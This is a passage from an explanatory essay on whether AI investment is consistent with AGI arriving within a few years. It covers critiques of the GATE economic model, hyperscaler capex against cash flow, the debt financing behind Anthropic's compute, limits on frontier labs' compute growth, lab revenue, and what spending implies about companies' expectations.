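Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper, thought that GATE greatly understates what advanced AI could do. He credited it with a better account than earlier models of how AI revenue pays for new chip factories. But he called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI systems that work faster or better than people. He wanted to know, for example, whether such systems could speed up AI research or the construction of chip factories. GATE's scenario at the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He spent only about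 three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, and he wasn't sure whether different settings would address his objections.

The model's structure supports him, at least on software. The planner buys software research with money, and more capable AI doesn't make that research more productive. Epoch AI also capped software efficiency, by default, at 10,000 times its 2025 level. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the pace Epoch cites for language models, it would reach the cap in about nine years.

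Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE therefore leaves out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing many more chips or a much larger economy. Users can make software improve by several factors of ten in a year, but only if they also let the whole economy grow by more than 1,000% a year.

People disagree about whether such an explosion is likely. Greenblatt later argued in a podcast episode, *Ryan Greenblatt*, that human-level AI systems might build runaway superintelligences by 2032. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long doubted this because he expected limits on compute and on data from human experts to slow progress. If Patel is right, buying more compute remains one of the main ways to speed up AI, as it is in GATE. But if Greenblatt is right, AGI may arrive sooner and transform the economy faster, while the world might need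 fewer chips to get there, so GATE's projected growth could be too slow and its projected investment too high.

Because GATE holds technology outside AI constant, its world can also automate every job without inventing any new medicines or materials. Including such inventions would make full automation more valuable, but perhaps not by much to the planner, because utility has a ceiling. At GATE's default settings, a tenfold rise in consumption moves utility 65% of the way from today's level to the ceiling, and a hundredfold rise moves it 87% of the way. If new inventions meant that full automation raised consumption a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the planner would value it only about a third more.

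They could also change when the investment should happen. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents DICE-AI, a model in which AI both automates tasks and speeds up innovation. If AI only speeds up innovation, the best rate of investment starts high and then declines, because new ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the rate generally rises, because the economic effects of automation build up gradually. With both effects, the rate falls and then rises. GATE models only automation, yet its planner spends heavily from the first year. Economists can therefore agree that automation will be very valuable and still disagree about how much of the money to spend now.

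## Is actual spending consistent with AGI within a few years?

Companies' annual spending on AI is a small fraction of GATE's $25 trillion, but it is growing very fast. If AGI needs far more compute than labs have now, this growth has to continue for most of the next few years for AGI to arrive in that time. That depends on whether companies can pay for it and what return they expect.

### Cash

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, with their capital expenditure (capex), which is what they pay for property and equipment. The difference is free cash flow. Using company filings, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued,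 capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

The date depends on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier can move it a quarter either way, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI also did not try to predict how much cash the new data centers would bring in.

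Third-quarter results fit the forecast. The table's figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, except Oracle's, which come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The total is approximate because the companies define free cash flow slightly differently.

| Company | When capex overtakes cash flow on Epoch's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had | −$5.4 billion (June to August) |
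| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | Third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than their trends implied. Alphabet had some unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion European fine, but would have been negative even without it. Amazon's holiday sales could still push the total back above zero for a quarter.

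Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% in the year to September, faster than Epoch's trend for the five hyperscalers. Its free cash flow still fell to −$42.4 billion, because it spent $94.8 billion more on property and equipment than in the year before, mostly for AI. All five companies remain profitable, since accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its life.

But they now need outside money to keep up the pace. If capex and operating cash flow both start at about $900 billion a year, roughly the current level, and both trends continue, the annual shortfall will be over $400 billion after one year and about $1.2 trillion after two. Some of the companies can raise a lot. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), together more than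 four times its shortfall. Oracle has less room to borrow because it already owes $125 billion and has a lower credit rating than its larger rivals (凤凰网, 2026, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元*).

Investors have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, their worst day ever, although *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also points to slowing growth in search advertising.

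None of this has slowed the spending yet. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) finds that the four companies other than Oracle had more than $210 billion of capex, including finance leases, in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and he expects about $1 trillion in 2027. These totals miss some of the build-out because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers (Federal Reserve, 2026). Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings once they open.

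### Credit

The labs have much less cash than the hyperscalers, so their growth depends more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the debt behind a $50 billion building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors have committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs (Google's AI chips) and $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites.

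The investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal, not to Anthropic. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips.

Broadcom, a supplier that benefits when Anthropic deploys more TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. Of the guaranteed debt, $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds and $24 billion pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion of the chip debt has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of the 2.75-point gap between the 5.75% and 8.5% rates, because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first.

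The data centers have a similar arrangement. Developers borrow to build them, the cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging for risks such as construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

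Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders agreed to much of the existing financing before Anthropic's revenue took off. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same deal structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028.

This case is good evidence for the next year or two but weaker evidence for deals ten times as large. Suppliers back all but 9% of the debt, so lenders were mostly trusting Broadcom and Google. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take up to $690 billion of debt, and guaranteeing the same share of it would expose suppliers to about $600 billion. They would lose less than that in a default, because the chips could be sold. But labs are most likely to default together, when demand for AI is weak and used chips are cheap. Anthropic has also grown faster than any other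 lab, and a slower-growing lab might not get the same terms.

The loans also don't show that lenders expect AGI. A lender earning 5.75% gets nothing extra if AI automates the whole economy. At an interest rate of about 6%, repaying the chip debt over five years would take roughly $8 billion a year. That was almost all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the program, but only about an eighth of its annualized revenue by July 2026. Lenders had to believe that Anthropic would keep growing for a while, which is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI.

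### Room to grow

Frontier labs have been able to grow faster than the AI industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that this can last only a few more years. He roughly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading labs probably used less than half.

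OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, two labs that together start with 20% of the stock would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales recently have, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years. Much of the remaining compute is committed under long-term contracts, so labs may have to pay a premium for it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another.

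Once the labs have most of the world's compute, they can't grow much faster than the world's supply. You puts total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and uses the same round figure for 2027. If the amount of compute that a dollar buys improves by a factor of e each year, then fourfold growth in compute requires

capex in 2030 = $1 trillion × (4/e)³

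AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year (e = 1.3), which would put capex in 2030 at $29 trillion. But in 2025 the world's AI compute tripled while hyperscaler capex rose only 70%, which suggests that e was closer to 1.8 and would put capex in 2030 at $11 trillion. These sums are roughly 10% to 25% of today's gross world product, and the higher one exceeds GATE's figure. You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

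Slower growth in capex would still buy a lot of compute:

| Growth of capex per year from 2027 | Capex in 2030 | Growth of yearly compute purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | 1.3 to 1.8 times a year |
| 23% (the trend in operating cash flow) | $1.9 trillion | 1.6 to 2.2 times a year |
| 70% (the trend in capex) | $4.9 trillion | 2.2 to 3.1 times a year |
| 122% to 208% | $11–29 trillion | 4 times a year |

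If yearly purchases grow fourfold each year, they reach 64 times their starting level in three years. If capex keeps growing by 70% a year, purchases reach that level about nine months to two years and three months later. If capex can grow only as fast as operating cash flow, the delay is between two and six years. A forecast of AGI by 2030 that relies on compute could still be right with the shorter delay, but probably not with the longer one. Either delay would have less effect on a forecast that relies mainly on better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the larger source of recent progress.

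Construction could slow growth even if there is enough money. Epoch argued in 2025 that compute scaling will slow because lead times are increasing. A lab can often find space for a slightly larger cluster, but a much larger one needs new buildings and power supplies. If investors want to see results from one step before they pay for the next, longer projects mean slower growth. For example, if each step is a tenfold increase, a two-year cycle allows growth of 3.2 times a year, while a three-year cycle allows only 2.2 times.

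There are some signs of this. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity. 凤凰网 also relays a Bloomberg report that work on a gas pipeline for Oracle's New Mexico data center is behind schedule, though Oracle says it sees no sign of delay to the project itself.

Companies can avoid part of the delay by committing earlier, before they know the return on their last round of spending. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. Such contracts make a sudden slowdown less likely, but more costly if revenue falls short.

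### Revenue

So far, revenue has grown even faster than capex. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year.

If the two labs' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation "very naive" and use it only to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will reshape the economy. Growth could slow long before AGI, though. Revenue surged after coding agents became widely useful in late 2025. It had also surged after ChatGPT's launch, but that surge soon slowed. Another surge may need another advance of the same size.

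The combined figure also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This probably inflates the total, and also its growth, because Anthropic has been growing faster.

Revenue growth may already have slowed during 2026. You and Bye note that the labs' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's later filing also suggests a slowdown. Its $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter was 58% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. If revenue had still been tripling every quarter, as it did early in the year, the annualized run rate of $65 billion at the end of July would have led to third-quarter revenue of about $20 billion. The lower figure fits growth of roughly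 threefold a year, which is still very fast. The comparison is crude because run rates are imprecise.

### What do the companies believe?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from spending to the expectations that would justify it. In their model, the output Y of the AI sector depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

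where α is one-third. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, enough to cover depreciation of 25% and a required return of 15%. The best amount of capital is then proportional to z. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital as before, they must think that productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

That is about what the data imply. The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced equipment that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. The paper adds up their capex from 2024 to 2027, partly from forecasts, and gets $2,452 billion. After depreciation, the implied rise in productivity is

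(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The result doesn't depend heavily on the forecast of $1,090 billion for 2027. If capex stayed at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the result would be 2.4.

The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this rise in productivity adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030. The paper's larger scenarios add 20% or 58%, but they assume one or two more booms of the same size, which the investment data don't imply. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in each of two years, to represent maximum uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* therefore treats the 5% scenario as the most useful for decisions.

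AGI would be a much bigger change. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by around 2028. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this would require the AI sector's output to grow about 22-fold after 2027, equivalent to three more booms.

A simpler calculation with their assumptions leads to a similar conclusion. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year indefinitely and a quarter of its capital wears out each year, its capital levels off at $4 trillion. To justify that much capital, AI has to earn $1.6 trillion a year after running costs. This is several times the revenue of today's generative AI companies, but only about 3% of what the world's workers are paid. Companies can therefore justify current spending without expecting AGI.

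Companies might expect AGI and still not spend more now. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so a company that expects AGI in 2030 has little reason to buy the chips for it in 2026, unless it fears it won't be able to get them later. In the simplest version of the Wachters' model, investment depends on productivity today and the chance of a boom next year, but not on later booms. In GATE, by contrast, early purchases remain useful later because training compute accumulates forever.

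The winner-take-all rivalry that Golub described could also make the companies look more optimistic about the technology than they are. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, and the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. This doesn't remove the problem, because a company's result could still reflect an expected gain in market share rather than better technology. If five equal companies each expected to take over the whole market, each would want five times as much capital, even if none of them expected AI to become more productive. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that their estimate would be too high if the boom is a bubble, and too low if managers are overly cautious or are holding back investment to protect a monopoly.

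Ordinary demand explains much of the spending too. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified its spending plans by predicting that the cloud business would grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence from Amazon or Alphabet in the third quarter.

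Some of this demand comes from the labs, however. Wachter and Wachter base their forecast of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on its commitments to supply seven gigawatts of compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs may have signed those contracts partly because they believe AGI is close. If they stopped believing that, some of what now looks like ordinary demand would disappear.

Spending after 2027 should be more informative. In the Wachters' model, once companies have built enough capacity for a single productivity boom, they need only replace worn-out equipment, and their capex falls to about $440 billion a year after 2030. With one more boom, it stays near $1.2 trillion. If the hyperscalers are still spending over $1 trillion a year in the early 2030s, a single boom will not justify it.
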